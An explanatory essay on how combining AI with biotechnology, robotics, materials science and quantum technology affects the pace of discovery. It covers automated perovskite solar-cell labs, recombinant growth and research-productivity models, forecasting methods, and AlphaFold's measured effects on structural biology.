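# AI combined with biotechnology, robotics, materials and quantum science: its effect on the pace of discovery, and how forecasters assess it

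## What technology convergence is and what counts as faster discovery

Technology convergence means combining separate technologies and disciplines to create products, methods or fields that none would create alone. A 2002 US report on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science popularized the idea among research funders. AI has renewed their interest because many governments, laboratories and forecasters expect discovery to speed up when researchers combine AI with biotechnology, robotics, materials science and quantum technology.

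One such combination is a line at Peking University that makes experimental perovskite solar cells, named after the crystal structure of their light-absorbing layer. *As AI moves deeper into scientific research, experts weigh its promise, limits* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua, describes how the line links 11 robotic workstations. An AI model proposes a recipe, robots make and measure the cells, and the model uses the measurements to propose the next recipe. Depositing the light-absorbing layer from a liquid is convenient, but a small change in an additive, in the heating or in the speed at which the liquid spins across the surface can ruin a cell. There are also far more possible recipes than anyone could try by hand.

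Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe what is evidently the same line in *Agentic Robotic Boxes for Perovskite Solar Cell Fabrication with Recipe Language Model*, though the lead researchers work at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and at EPFL in Lausanne, and Peking University is one of several partners. They converted the ingredients and settings from more than 60,000 published studies into a standard code, then trained a general-purpose language model (software that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it) on the result. Seven of the sealed boxes handle liquids away from moisture and oxygen, three add further layers in a vacuum, and the last takes measurements. Over 50,764 cells, the best efficiency (the share of incoming light energy that a cell turns into electricity) rose to 27.0%, or 26.5% when certified, which is roughly level with the best cells made by skilled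 people.

It is hard to tell from the efficiency record alone how much of the rise to credit to the AI, because better choices by the model and a longer list of recipe features to vary may both have contributed. For the first 7,680 cells, the system could vary 15 features, and no cell exceeded 17.4%. The team then extended the list to 46 features, adding options such as additives and an extra layer one molecule thick, and the best cells reached about 23%. The final figure came with a list of 88 features.

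### Convergence as product and as process

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes two senses of "convergence" in *Technology convergence* (2025). The first is a product that combines several technologies, such as a brain-computer interface, which joins sensors, neuroscience and AI so that a person can control a device by thought. The second is the process of bringing fields together, often in institutions built for the purpose, which the OECD calls convergence spaces. The solar-cell line is an example of both. It is a hybrid machine, and it exists because chemists, roboticists and language-model engineers found a recipe format that both the model and the robots could read.

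The process of convergence takes two forms. In co-evolution, the technologies stay distinct but each advances the other. The OECD gives the example of AI and computing hardware, where faster chips make AI more capable. Demand for AI also pays for the next generation of chips, though the OECD doesn't mention this. In fusion, knowledge and tools merge into a new field. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, emerged this way from chemistry, physics, engineering, the life sciences and materials science, according to *Learn About Convergence Research*, a guide from the US National Science Foundation.

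Business writers use the term in yet another sense. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Is Redefining Competitive Advantage* (2026) places convergence in a framework of "combination, convergence and compounding" and focuses on which companies and countries pull ahead commercially.

These definitions are broad, so it helps to test them on a borderline case. Suppose a biologist finishes a study and asks a chatbot to tidy the English of the paper. The edited paper is not a hybrid product. The editing is not co-evolution either, because it doesn't change how biologists study cells or how engineers build chatbots, and it creates no new field. It also fails a stricter test. *What is convergence research?* (2026), from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR), reduces the NSF definition to four required elements: an important problem drives the work, people with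 widely differing expertise take part, they closely integrate their ideas and methods, and the outcome would not be possible otherwise. The biologist may have an important problem, but the other three elements are missing. The editing does not even meet the weaker standard that NSF NCAR calls multidisciplinary, in which researchers from two or more disciplines work side by side and share knowledge, data or tools.

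The answer changes if the same biologist asks a model trained on protein sequences to suggest mutations, makes the mutated proteins, and gives the measurements to a computer scientist who retrains the model. Some cases fall between these two, such as using a chatbot to write the code for the statistical analysis, and the four elements do not specify how deep the blending has to go. It is debatable whether even the solar-cell line meets the last element, because its way of making cells was new but people had already made cells about as efficient.

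The chatbot may still save the biologist a week, so AI can speed up a scientist's work without convergence. A statistic comparing scientists who use AI with those who do not will therefore mix uses that involve convergence with uses that do not.

### The five fields

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Most current systems learn to do this from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. In a laboratory, an AI system might predict a protein's shape or, as on the solar-cell line, choose what to try next.

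Biotechnology applies science and technology to living organisms, or to their parts and products, to produce knowledge, goods and services. This definition also comes from the OECD, and Eurostat's *Glossary:Biotechnology* (2021) reproduces it for the EU's statistics. It covers brewing as well as gene editing. Synthetic biology is the branch in which engineers design stretches of DNA to give cells new functions.

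A robot is a programmed machine that can travel, handle objects or position them with some autonomy. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) takes this definition from an international standard. Most laboratory robots are either mechanical arms or devices that move small amounts of liquid between containers.

Materials scientists study how a solid's composition, its internal structure and the way it was made determine what it can do, such as conduct electricity or absorb light. In much of their practical work, they search for better battery electrodes, alloys, magnets and solar cells.

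Quantum technology uses two effects that appear at the scale of atoms. In superposition, a particle is in a combination of states until someone measures it. In entanglement, particles share a state that can't be captured by describing each particle separately. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, while an ordinary bit is one or the other. The OECD's *Quantum Technologies as a New Paradigm for Digital Economies and Societies* ranks quantum sensors as the most mature branch, with atomic clocks already used in satellite navigation, followed by secure quantum communication. Quantum computers rank last because their delicate states make them prone to errors.

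### The design-build-test-learn cycle

When AI and robots work together in a laboratory, they usually follow a loop that synthetic biologists call the design-build-test-learn cycle. *A Generalized Platform for Artificial Intelligence-Powered Autonomous Enzyme Engineering* (2025) summarises how scientists at CABBI, a US bioenergy research centre, used this cycle to try to improve enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions.

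The design step begins with a target, such as an enzyme that stays active in less acidic conditions, and any limits the researchers set. Software then ranks the possible changes. At CABBI, a language model trained on proteins and a second model of how mutations affect one another picked the first set of variants.

Building a variant requires making the altered DNA and putting it into cells that will produce the enzyme. CABBI did this in a biofoundry, an automated facility that combines robotics, computer-aided design and data handling (US Department of Energy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Synthetic Biology, and Robotics Combine to Improve Enzymes*, 2026).

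Testing means measuring what the variant does. *Designer Enzymes*, a review of enzymes that break down mould toxins in stored grain, recommends measuring stability and performance in real materials as well as raw activity. Early rounds can use purified enzymes in simple mixtures, but later rounds should use conditions closer to actual food, or the cycle will produce an enzyme that works only in a test tube.

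In the learn step, the researchers or their software compare the measurements with the predictions, update the model and choose the next batch of experiments. The best next experiment is sometimes one whose outcome the model predicts with the least certainty, because its result adds the most information. *Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Microbiome Engineering* calls it essential to record failures as well as successes. A model trained only on successes cannot learn what distinguishes them from failures. The CABBI group completed the cycle four times in four weeks.

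Few laboratories can match that pace, and their speed often depends on the organism. Microbes can fill a flask in hours, and a biofoundry can shorten their cycle to weeks or even days, whereas in plants the slow steps are getting the DNA in and waiting for growth, as *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* points out. People also often remain part of the cycle. Spannenkrebs, Eiermann and colleagues (2025) observed in *Closing the loop* that robots had made data collection much quicker, but scientists still often collated and analysed the results by hand before they could reprogram the machines. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out and the results go straight back to the software.

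### Five meanings of faster discovery

Someone who claims that AI speeds up discovery may have any of five quantities in mind.

1. More candidates proposed. A model suggests more molecules, materials or hypotheses than people would have. Once the model exists each extra suggestion costs almost nothing, so this number is the easiest to raise and the least informative.

2. Less time per experiment. The honest measure is time on the calendar, with repairs and deliveries included. In one automated enzyme project the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *‘Self-driving lab’ speeds protein discovery process* counts almost six months, two and a half of them spent waiting for parts.

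3. More papers. Xinhua cites a Chinese report that found the number of papers on AI for science had more than doubled worldwide in five years. Such a count also rises when scientists move into a fashionable subject or relabel what they were doing before.

4. More validated findings. Here somebody has checked the result and it has held up, preferably somebody other than its discoverer. The half-point between 27.0% and 26.5% on the solar-cell line is a small instance of what checking does to a number. GeneScientist, a Chinese system for crop breeding, has by Xinhua's account identified and validated dozens of previously unreported gene functions in crops such as rice and maize, and those count here, as a list of suspected functions would not.

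5. More useful products. A farmer, patient or manufacturer ends up with something that works outside the laboratory.

Solar cells show how far apart the last two can be. *Autonomous closed loop framework for reproducible perovskite solar cells* describes another system that combines machine learning with automated manufacturing. Its best cell reached an efficiency of 27.22% on an area of 0.05 square centimetres. Mini-modules of 21.4 square centimetres reached 23.49%, but a rooftop panel is closer to 20,000 square centimetres. The devices kept 98.7% of their initial efficiency after 1,200 hours, which is a good result, but that is only 50 days, and buyers expect a panel to last for decades.

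An invented example shows how the number of candidates can rise tenfold while the number of products stays the same. A laboratory is looking for a coating to protect solar cells from the weather. Each year its chemists think of 1,000 candidates and can make and test 200, of which 20 pass. Coatings that pass must then be left outdoors for a year, on a test roof with room for five. One of the five survives, and a manufacturer adopts it. The laboratory then buys an AI model that proposes 10,000 candidates a year, on average no better than the chemists' own. The chemists can still make only 200 and the roof still holds five, so one coating a year still reaches the manufacturer. If the laboratory adds robots that make and test 2,000 a year, 200 coatings pass the first test and the laboratory can publish many papers about them, but the manufacturer still gets only one coating a year because the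 roof holds five.

A model that better predicted which coatings were durable would increase output, even though one that generated more candidates did not. If three of the five coatings survived the year instead of one, output would triple with no additional candidates.

### Foresight and forecasting

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, usually without probabilities, to help someone decide what to do now. A forecast, by contrast, gives a probability or a date. The World Science and Technology Development Forum, which met in Chongqing in 2026, published a list of "Top 10 Science and Technology Foresights", and according to Xinhua one entry is autonomous research agents for original scientific discovery. A ministry could use that entry, for instance, to check whether its safety rules cover unstaffed laboratories. But forecasters could not later score the entry as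 right or wrong, because it has no date and no threshold for what counts as autonomous or original.

A forecast on the same subject might give a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, a company will be selling a material whose key experiments an AI system chose, ran and interpreted. This forecast can be wrong, but a single outcome will not settle whether 60% was a good estimate. Checking that requires many forecasts. If a forecaster has given 60% to a hundred such statements, about sixty of them should come true.

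Many statements about AI and science sound like forecasts but cannot be scored. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, argue that future research will rely on deep collaboration, in which AI explores and optimises at scale while people frame the problems and exercise critical judgement. Mo Fanyang, vice dean of the School of AI for Science at Peking University, went further in Xinhua's article and said that scientific taste, experimental validation and responsible judgement will always be values that only human scientists can uphold. Either view may be a sensible guide to running a laboratory today, but neither comes with a probability, and Mo's claim has no date by which it could be checked.

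Forecasters also have to specify what they are measuring. "AI will double the pace of discovery by 2030" could be true if discovery is measured by the number of papers published but false if it is measured by the number of new products, so two forecasters who disagree about it may only be counting different things.

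## Why combining fields might speed up discovery

The expectation that convergence speeds up discovery rests on a theory about where new ideas come from. It has four premises:

1. Most new ideas are recombinations, meaning that someone made them by combining existing ideas.
2. Possible combinations across fields outnumber those within fields.
3. AI can find the promising combinations more cheaply than people can.
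4. Advances in one field improve the tools that other fields use.

If all four premises hold, discovery should accelerate when researchers combine AI with other fields. But the pace could still stay steady or even fall, so the size of each effect also matters.

### Weitzman's model of recombination

In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) compared research to an agricultural station that breeds new plants by crossing old ones. One of his examples was Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials before finding a lamp filament that worked. A successful combination then becomes an ingredient for others, as the light bulb did for the headlight and the desk lamp.

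In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, the economist Matt Clancy uses small numbers to illustrate how this process builds up. A society with 100 ideas can form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of them work, it gains 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas now form 11,026 pairs, and the 6,076 untested ones yield about 61 more ideas. Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds, but then the number of possible ideas to investigate jumps from 1.6 million in one round to 153 million in the next.

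But testing takes money. Clancy supposes that each test costs $1 million. The US economy produced $21 trillion in 2020, enough to pay for 21 million tests if it had been spent on nothing else. That would cover the round of 1.6 million pairs but not the round of 153 million. From that point on, the pace depends only on how much society can spend on testing, so extra ideas don't raise it. Weitzman's main conclusion is that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to process them into usable form. The test roof with room for only five solar-cell coatings is a small example of this limit.

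The model produces steady growth after that point only if the share of combinations that work stays constant. Growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine, and it can rise without limit if they become easier to combine. Weitzman could not determine which of these cases applies to the real world.

It is hard to test whether most ideas are recombinations, because almost any invention looks like one if the parts can be anything. Patent records at least show how inventors reuse parts. *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies* (Clancy, 2018) examined more than 80 years of US patents, using 13,517 patent categories to represent technological components. In its model, inventors use up the best combinations, but they also learn which components go well together, which makes further combinations feasible. The patents fit this model, so recombination can slow invention down as well as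 speed it up.

### Whether combinations across fields are worth more

Suppose four fields have 1,000 ideas each. The 4,000 ideas form 7,998,000 possible pairs. Of these, 1,998,000 pair ideas from the same field (499,500 in each), and the other 6,000,000 pair ideas from different fields. If researchers all stay within their own field, they miss about three-quarters of the possible pairs.

This calculation counts every pair, whether or not it is valuable. The growth economist Charles Jones recounts in *Growth and Ideas* that George Akerlof responded to a similar calculation by asking how many of the combinations were like chicken ice cream. If a pair within a field were three times as likely to be valuable as a pair across fields, both groups would contain almost the same number of valuable ones, even though there are about three times as many pairs across fields.

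The best-known evidence on this point is *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, by Uzzi and colleagues (2013). They analysed the reference lists of 17.9 million papers from all scientific fields. For every two works cited in the same paper, they recorded which journals the works came from. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number to and from each paper the same, to see how often each pair of journals would occur by chance. They classed a pair as conventional if it occurred more often than that and as novel if it occurred less often.

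Uzzi and colleagues gave each paper two scores, one for its typical pair and one for its most unusual pairs. They defined a "hit" as a paper among the 5% most cited over eight years. Papers that were highly conventional but contained novel pairs became hits 9.11% of the time. The rate was 5.82% for papers that were only highly conventional, 5.33% for papers that only had novel pairs, and 2.05% for papers with neither trait. Citations peaked among papers whose typical pair was more conventional than that of about 90% of papers.

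This evidence supports a modest form of combining fields, in which researchers add a few unusual elements to otherwise familiar work. It does not support mixing fields as widely as possible. Combining disciplines is not always novel, since only 40.1% of journal pairs from different disciplines were rarer than expected by chance in the 1990s. Teams were more likely to produce novel pairs, which appeared in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors and 36.1% of papers by a single author.

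The study is imperfect evidence about discovery because citations measure attention, and a much-cited finding can be wrong or useless. Its hit rates also leave out most of the unusual combinations that researchers tried and abandoned, since failures rarely reach a journal.

### AI as a filter

Suppose that one in a million of the 7,998,000 pairs is valuable, or about eight in total. A laboratory that tests 10,000 random pairs a year would find one valuable pair a century on average. An AI model that raised the hit rate a hundredfold would increase this to one a year with the same number of tests.

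The filter speeds up the search without increasing the number of valuable pairs. If it misses none of them, it cuts the list to about 80,000 pairs, which the laboratory will finish testing in eight years instead of 800. Each discovery can then be paired with the 4,000 original ideas, but at a rate of one in a million, those 4,000 new pairs will contain only 0.004 valuable ones on average. The search will therefore run out of discoveries. It would keep producing them only if each discovery led to at least one more on average, which would require about one pair in 4,000 to be valuable.

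In *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (2018), Clancy notes that inventors can exhaust the pool of combinations unless they add novel connections, and he finds that US patents have made fewer such connections since the 1950s. A filter might reverse that trend if it led people to new kinds of connection, but not if it only helped them exploit familiar combinations faster.

Better prediction can also raise or lower the demand for testing, as Agrawal, McHale and Oettl show in *Superhuman science*. If each test in the example costs $10,000, a random search costs $10 billion per discovery, while a filtered search costs $100 million. For a discovery worth $1 billion, the filter makes an unprofitable search profitable, so demand for tests rises. But a company that needs only one discovery, and would have paid for a random search to get it, will run fewer tests.

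### The Agrawal-McHale-Oettl model

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019), an earlier paper by the same three economists, builds AI into a model of economic growth. In the model, the world has a stock of A ideas, and a single researcher can reach A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can reach 10 ideas out of 100 but only 100 out of 10,000, so the share drops from 10% to 1% as knowledge grows. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. With 10 ideas, a researcher can form 1,024 combinations, counting sets of every size, and each further idea doubles the number.

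Another parameter, θ, describes how well researchers can search those combinations. When θ is zero, discoveries rise only in proportion to the number of ideas within reach, as if researchers could change just one ingredient at a time. When θ is above zero, discoveries rise with the number of combinations, which grows far faster than the number of ideas.

AI can affect either parameter. A tool that finds relevant papers raises φ, which raises growth permanently. In the simplest version of the model, long-run growth equals the growth rate of the number of researchers divided by (1 − φ). If that number grows by 1% a year, an increase in φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises growth from 2% to 2.5%. A tool that predicts which combinations will work raises θ, but this raises growth only temporarily, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number of combinations will eventually overwhelm any AI and bring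 θ back towards zero.

The boost is temporary because of that assumption, not because of a finding about AI. If θ stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually rise without bound. Agrawal and colleagues chose to avoid this outcome because it would break any reasonable growth model. Clancy defends the assumption by pointing out that 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. But a large search space is not necessarily hard to search. A protein chain can fold in an astronomical number of ways, and AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts its shape without trying them all.

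In the model, specialists can also make more discoveries by pooling their knowledge. Two researchers who each know ten different ideas have 2,048 combinations between them if they work apart and 1,048,576 if they pool what they know. Pooling leads to more discoveries only when θ is above zero, because at zero the researchers can't search the extra combinations. In this model, AI that searches well therefore makes combining fields more valuable.

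Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's AI for Science programme, argues in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that AI can do some of the pooling by itself. Kohli observes that almost nobody is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics, whereas an AI system can take in both and connect them. In the model, this corresponds to a higher φ, the change that has the permanent effect.

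The claim about what AI systems can absorb is sound, but Kohli's leading examples are weaker evidence that AI connects fields. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, and another DeepMind system, GNoME, predicts which crystals are stable. Each learned from large datasets within a single science, and AlphaFold's developers worked closely with structural biologists. Both are good examples of AI searching a vast space of possibilities, but not of AI finding an idea in physics that would solve a problem in genetics. Scientists who use AI also tend to study a narrower range of topics, whereas one would expect a wider range if AI's main effect were to connect distant fields.

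### Better tools for other fields

History has many examples of one field supplying tools to another. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in VoxEU that science and technology influence each other, and that science depends on the instruments technology provides. Nineteenth-century physicists learned more about energy from the steam engine than its builders learned from them. Agrawal and colleagues call technologies that help people produce knowledge, such as the microscope and X-ray crystallography, "meta technologies".

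AlphaFold is a more recent case. Biologists used X-ray crystallography, a technique from physics, to work out many of the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. It now gives biologists predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Kohli describes AI as an "invention for invention" and compares the process to a flywheel in which each turn amplifies the next.

The cycle in which discoveries lead to better tools, and better tools speed up discovery, can also slow down. If the remaining problems get harder as the tools improve, each round may add less than the one before. The OECD expects powerful synergies from combining these fields but acknowledges that evidence to guide policy is still limited.

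### The objection that ideas get harder to find

Economists describe this contest between better tools and harder problems with an idea production function, an equation in which the output of new ideas depends on research effort and on the existing stock of ideas. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, discuss this version:

growth rate of A = c × S ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever. If β is positive, a fixed number of researchers will produce slower and slower growth, and keeping the rate constant will take more and more of them.

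Bloom and colleagues measured US progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that extra workers and machines do not explain. They measured research effort by spending on research and other intellectual products, adjusted for the wages of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen by a factor of 23, while research productivity, the progress per unit of effort, has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5.3% a year. The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

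They found similar declines in narrower areas. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. But research productivity in cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and by one of two measures it also rose for cotton yields between 1969 and 2009.

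Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, so each new idea has to add more in absolute terms than the last. They acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The 41-fold decline therefore doesn't mean that researchers make one forty-first as many discoveries as they used to. Research productivity in this sense could fall even if the number of validated findings per scientist held steady.

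### When extra AI researchers would be enough

The natural reply is that AI adds research effort. If software can do the work of millions of scientists, S can rise faster than ideas get harder to find. Whether this reply is right depends on β and how S grows.

A single jump in research effort is not enough to make technology grow faster permanently. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the economy as a whole. At that value, a permanent tenfold increase in effort raises the growth rate for a while, but the rate then drifts back to where it would have been. Technology ends up about twice as advanced as it would have been without the increase.

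Faster growth in research effort has a larger effect, because long-run technological growth equals the growth rate of effort divided by β. If effort grows by 4.3% a year, the average since the 1930s, technology grows by about 1.3% a year. Sustaining technological growth of 10% a year would require effort to grow by 34% a year. AI might make that possible for some time, since people can copy software and build more computers, but the result would be fast, steady growth rather than continual acceleration.

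Progress can keep accelerating only if better technology increases research effort. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology increases research effort by γ%. The growth rate then rises over time if γ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal and falls if γ is smaller. For the whole economy, a 1% improvement would have to increase effort by more than 3.4%, which is a demanding requirement. For chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at only 0.2. If AI could do the research and 1% denser chips provided 1% more research effort, progress in chips would accelerate. Joint progress in AI and computing hardware is therefore more likely to accelerate itself than technological progress in general.

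Extra output can also fund more research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* examines a calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu that depends on α, the percentage by which output rises when society adds 1% to all the inputs it can accumulate, with technology held fixed. Using a return on research of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' work, they find that growth keeps accelerating if α is above 0.68, so that the two numbers add up to more than 1. Doubling the inputs then more than doubles output, which funds a larger increase in the next round.

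As long as people do most of the work, society can accumulate mainly buildings and machines as inputs, and α is around a third. The sum is then about 0.65, and growth does not take off. If AI could do nearly every job, society could accumulate workers as well, and α would approach 1. The strongest form of the reply therefore holds only if AI replaces most human labour, not just labour in research. The foundation objects that the calculation also assumes society can always offset falling research productivity by adding more inputs. That assumption would fail if an essential step, such as a clinical trial, could not speed up along with the rest, a limit known in computer science as Amdahl's law.

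All of these calculations assume that a shortage of research effort holds back growth. Teresa Fort and four colleagues dispute this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of US companies over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs a large supply of AI researchers, but if Fort and colleagues are right, something else may be limiting growth. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since companies can change how readily they file them.

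*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025), which does not rely on patent counts, also found rising returns to research. Census data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 showed that research had become more effective at raising a company's productivity. Ando, Bessen and Wang suggest that overall growth still stagnated because new ideas made rivals' technologies obsolete sooner. If so, AI that helped every company invent faster could also shorten the useful life of each invention, and the economy would gain less than one would expect from the number of inventions.

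## AI in biotechnology and drug development

Biology provides some of the best evidence on how much research speeds up when AI makes one of its steps easy, which cannot be determined from growth models. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released 365,000 protein structure predictions from AlphaFold 2, so economists can compare research before and after that date. A few drugs designed with AI's help have also reached large trials in patients.

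### How a protein structure model works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that affects what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape is much harder. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) estimate that this takes months to years for a single protein and costs perhaps $100,000 or more. Databases therefore hold the amino acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, but scientists have determined the shapes of fewer than 0.1% of them by experiment.

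AlphaFold 2 looks up sequences from other organisms that are related to the protein's own. Suppose the 20th amino acid in a chain has a positive charge, the 80th has a negative charge, and the two hold each other in place. A mutation that reverses one charge may ruin the protein unless another mutation reverses the other. If the two positions tend to change together across hundreds of species, they are probably close together in the folded protein, even though they are 60 links apart on the chain. Enough of these clues rule out most possible shapes.

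A neural network turns the clues into coordinates for the atoms. It is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, but DeepMind trained it on proteins instead of text (Fortune, 2025). It also gives each amino acid a confidence score out of 100. These scores closely track the accuracy of the predictions on proteins that DeepMind left out of the training data.

The network could learn only because biologists had spent decades collecting known protein structures. Since the early 1970s, they have deposited about 130,000 unique structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and journals have required them to do so since the 1990s. A contest held every two years tests prediction methods on new structures that the contestants have not seen. Its assessors treat a score of 90 out of 100 as being as accurate as an experiment. Until 2016, winners rarely scored above 40. The first AlphaFold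 averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

Later models cover more than single proteins. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein.

### Designing proteins and genomes

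A protein designer instead starts with what the protein should do, such as attach to a particular virus, and needs a sequence that will do it.

One common method of protein design uses three models in turn. The first, RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, generates the protein's shape. Its developers added random noise to known protein structures and trained the model to remove it. To create a new protein, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the designer's requirements towards a shape that fits the target. A second model, ProteinMPNN, proposes sequences that should fold into that shape. A structure model such as AlphaFold then predicts how each sequence will fold. The designer discards the sequences predicted to miss the intended shape and tests the rest in the laboratory.

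Designing antibodies with AI can greatly reduce the number of failed experiments. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), the US start-up Chai Discovery reported that 16% of the antibodies its Chai-2 model designed from scratch were hits, meaning that they attached to their targets. The company called this a hundredfold improvement on earlier computational methods. At that rate, a laboratory that makes 20 antibodies can expect about three hits. At a hundredth of that rate, it would need to make about 625 to expect one. An antibody that attaches to its target is still far from being a proven treatment.

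Genome models work with DNA directly. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained Evo 2 on about 9 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter, much as a language model predicts the next word. The model can write new sequences, and it can flag a mutation as probably harmful when it gives the altered sequence a low probability. In 2025, researchers at the institute and at Stanford University used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts how changing a single letter of DNA will affect the activity of nearby genes. People could misuse biological design tools, so some developers restrict what data the tools are trained on or who can use them.

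### Where these models fail

Many proteins change shape as they work, but AlphaFold usually predicts a single default shape. It may miss the shape a protein takes when a drug or another protein is attached, which is often the one a drug designer needs. Its predictions can also be wrong where its confidence scores are high. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were a meaningful distance from their correct positions.

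Predictions are also worse for proteins with few known relatives, because there are fewer clues about which amino acids are close together. Many other biological questions have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. For instance, no public archive holds 130,000 reliable measurements of how new molecules affect the human liver.

A protein's structure can help a chemist design a molecule that blocks the protein, but even a perfect structure would not show what happens in a whole cell. The cell may compensate through another route, or the protein may turn out to have little to do with the disease.

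### Hypotheses from AI agents

Some developers are also using AI to choose what to study. In 2025, Google tested its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, on how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working on this question. Their answer, then unpublished, was that the DNA is packaged with tails from different viruses. The system ranked the same explanation first. The match is impressive, but a 2023 paper by the group had already described how this DNA takes tails from viruses, so the system had a substantial hint.

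Robin, an agent system from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposed that ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, might treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Human researchers ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and suggested what to try next. Ripasudil helped retinal cells in a dish clear debris. This confirms the hypothesis about cells but does not show that the drug would preserve anyone's sight.

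Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, accept that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but describe the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal". A computer can check a proposed solution in mathematics at almost no cost, so a system can learn from huge numbers of attempts, whereas each test in biology is slow and expensive and may give an ambiguous result. Confirmed hypotheses are also weak evidence of how good a system is unless its developers report how many of its hypotheses failed.

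### What AlphaFold changed in research

AlphaFold's effects are easier to measure because so many scientists have used it. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, evaluated them in a commissioned study supported by Google DeepMind. The study, *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), analysed 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. It traced which papers cited AlphaFold 2 directly, which cited it through other papers, and which researchers and laboratories wrote them.

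They used ordinary structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and similar molecules, as the baseline. They also compared AlphaFold 2 with other highly cited advances in the field, some based on AI and some not. The second comparison matters because researchers who adopt any major new method may be unusually productive or well funded.

| Outcome | AlphaFold 2 compared with ordinary structural biology | Other recent advances |
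|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | 45–49% more | Smaller increase |
| Papers per researcher | 2.5% more | Mostly similar |
| Papers per laboratory | 5.1% more (marginally significant) | Mostly similar |
| Citations per paper | 28.9% more | Similar |
| Chance that a clinical article cites the paper | About double | Just over half the increase for protein prediction methods |
| Clinical citations per researcher or laboratory | No significant change | Almost no significant change |

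Researchers who built on other advances made similar gains in papers and citations, so those gains are weak evidence that AI had a distinctive effect. The difference between AlphaFold 2 and the other advances is clearer in experimental structures, and the structures linked to AlphaFold 2 tended to be less like those already known. The Innovation Growth Lab itself describes the impact on applied innovation as "moderate and mixed".

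Google DeepMind (2025) reports an increase of over 40% in structures submitted by researchers who use AlphaFold 2. However, Hill and Stein examined 61,638 experimental structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, and found almost no change in the overall rate among all researchers after AlphaFold's release.

Both findings can be true. If the most productive half of a field adopted a useless tool, they would still deposit more structures than the other half, and the field's total would stay the same. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to account for this by matching researchers on their earlier records, but they acknowledge that they could not rule it out. They also treated citing AlphaFold as a sign of using it, although a scientist can cite it without relying on it.

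AlphaFold changed how biologists determine protein structures. In the most common method, they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and work out the structure from the pattern the X-rays make. The last step is easier if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein. Among proteins with no similar known structure, just under half of the X-ray projects used this shortcut before AlphaFold's release. The share then rose by 21 percentage points, because a predicted structure could serve as the starting point. The total number of structures may have stayed flat because other steps, such as growing the crystals, still limited how quickly biologists could work.

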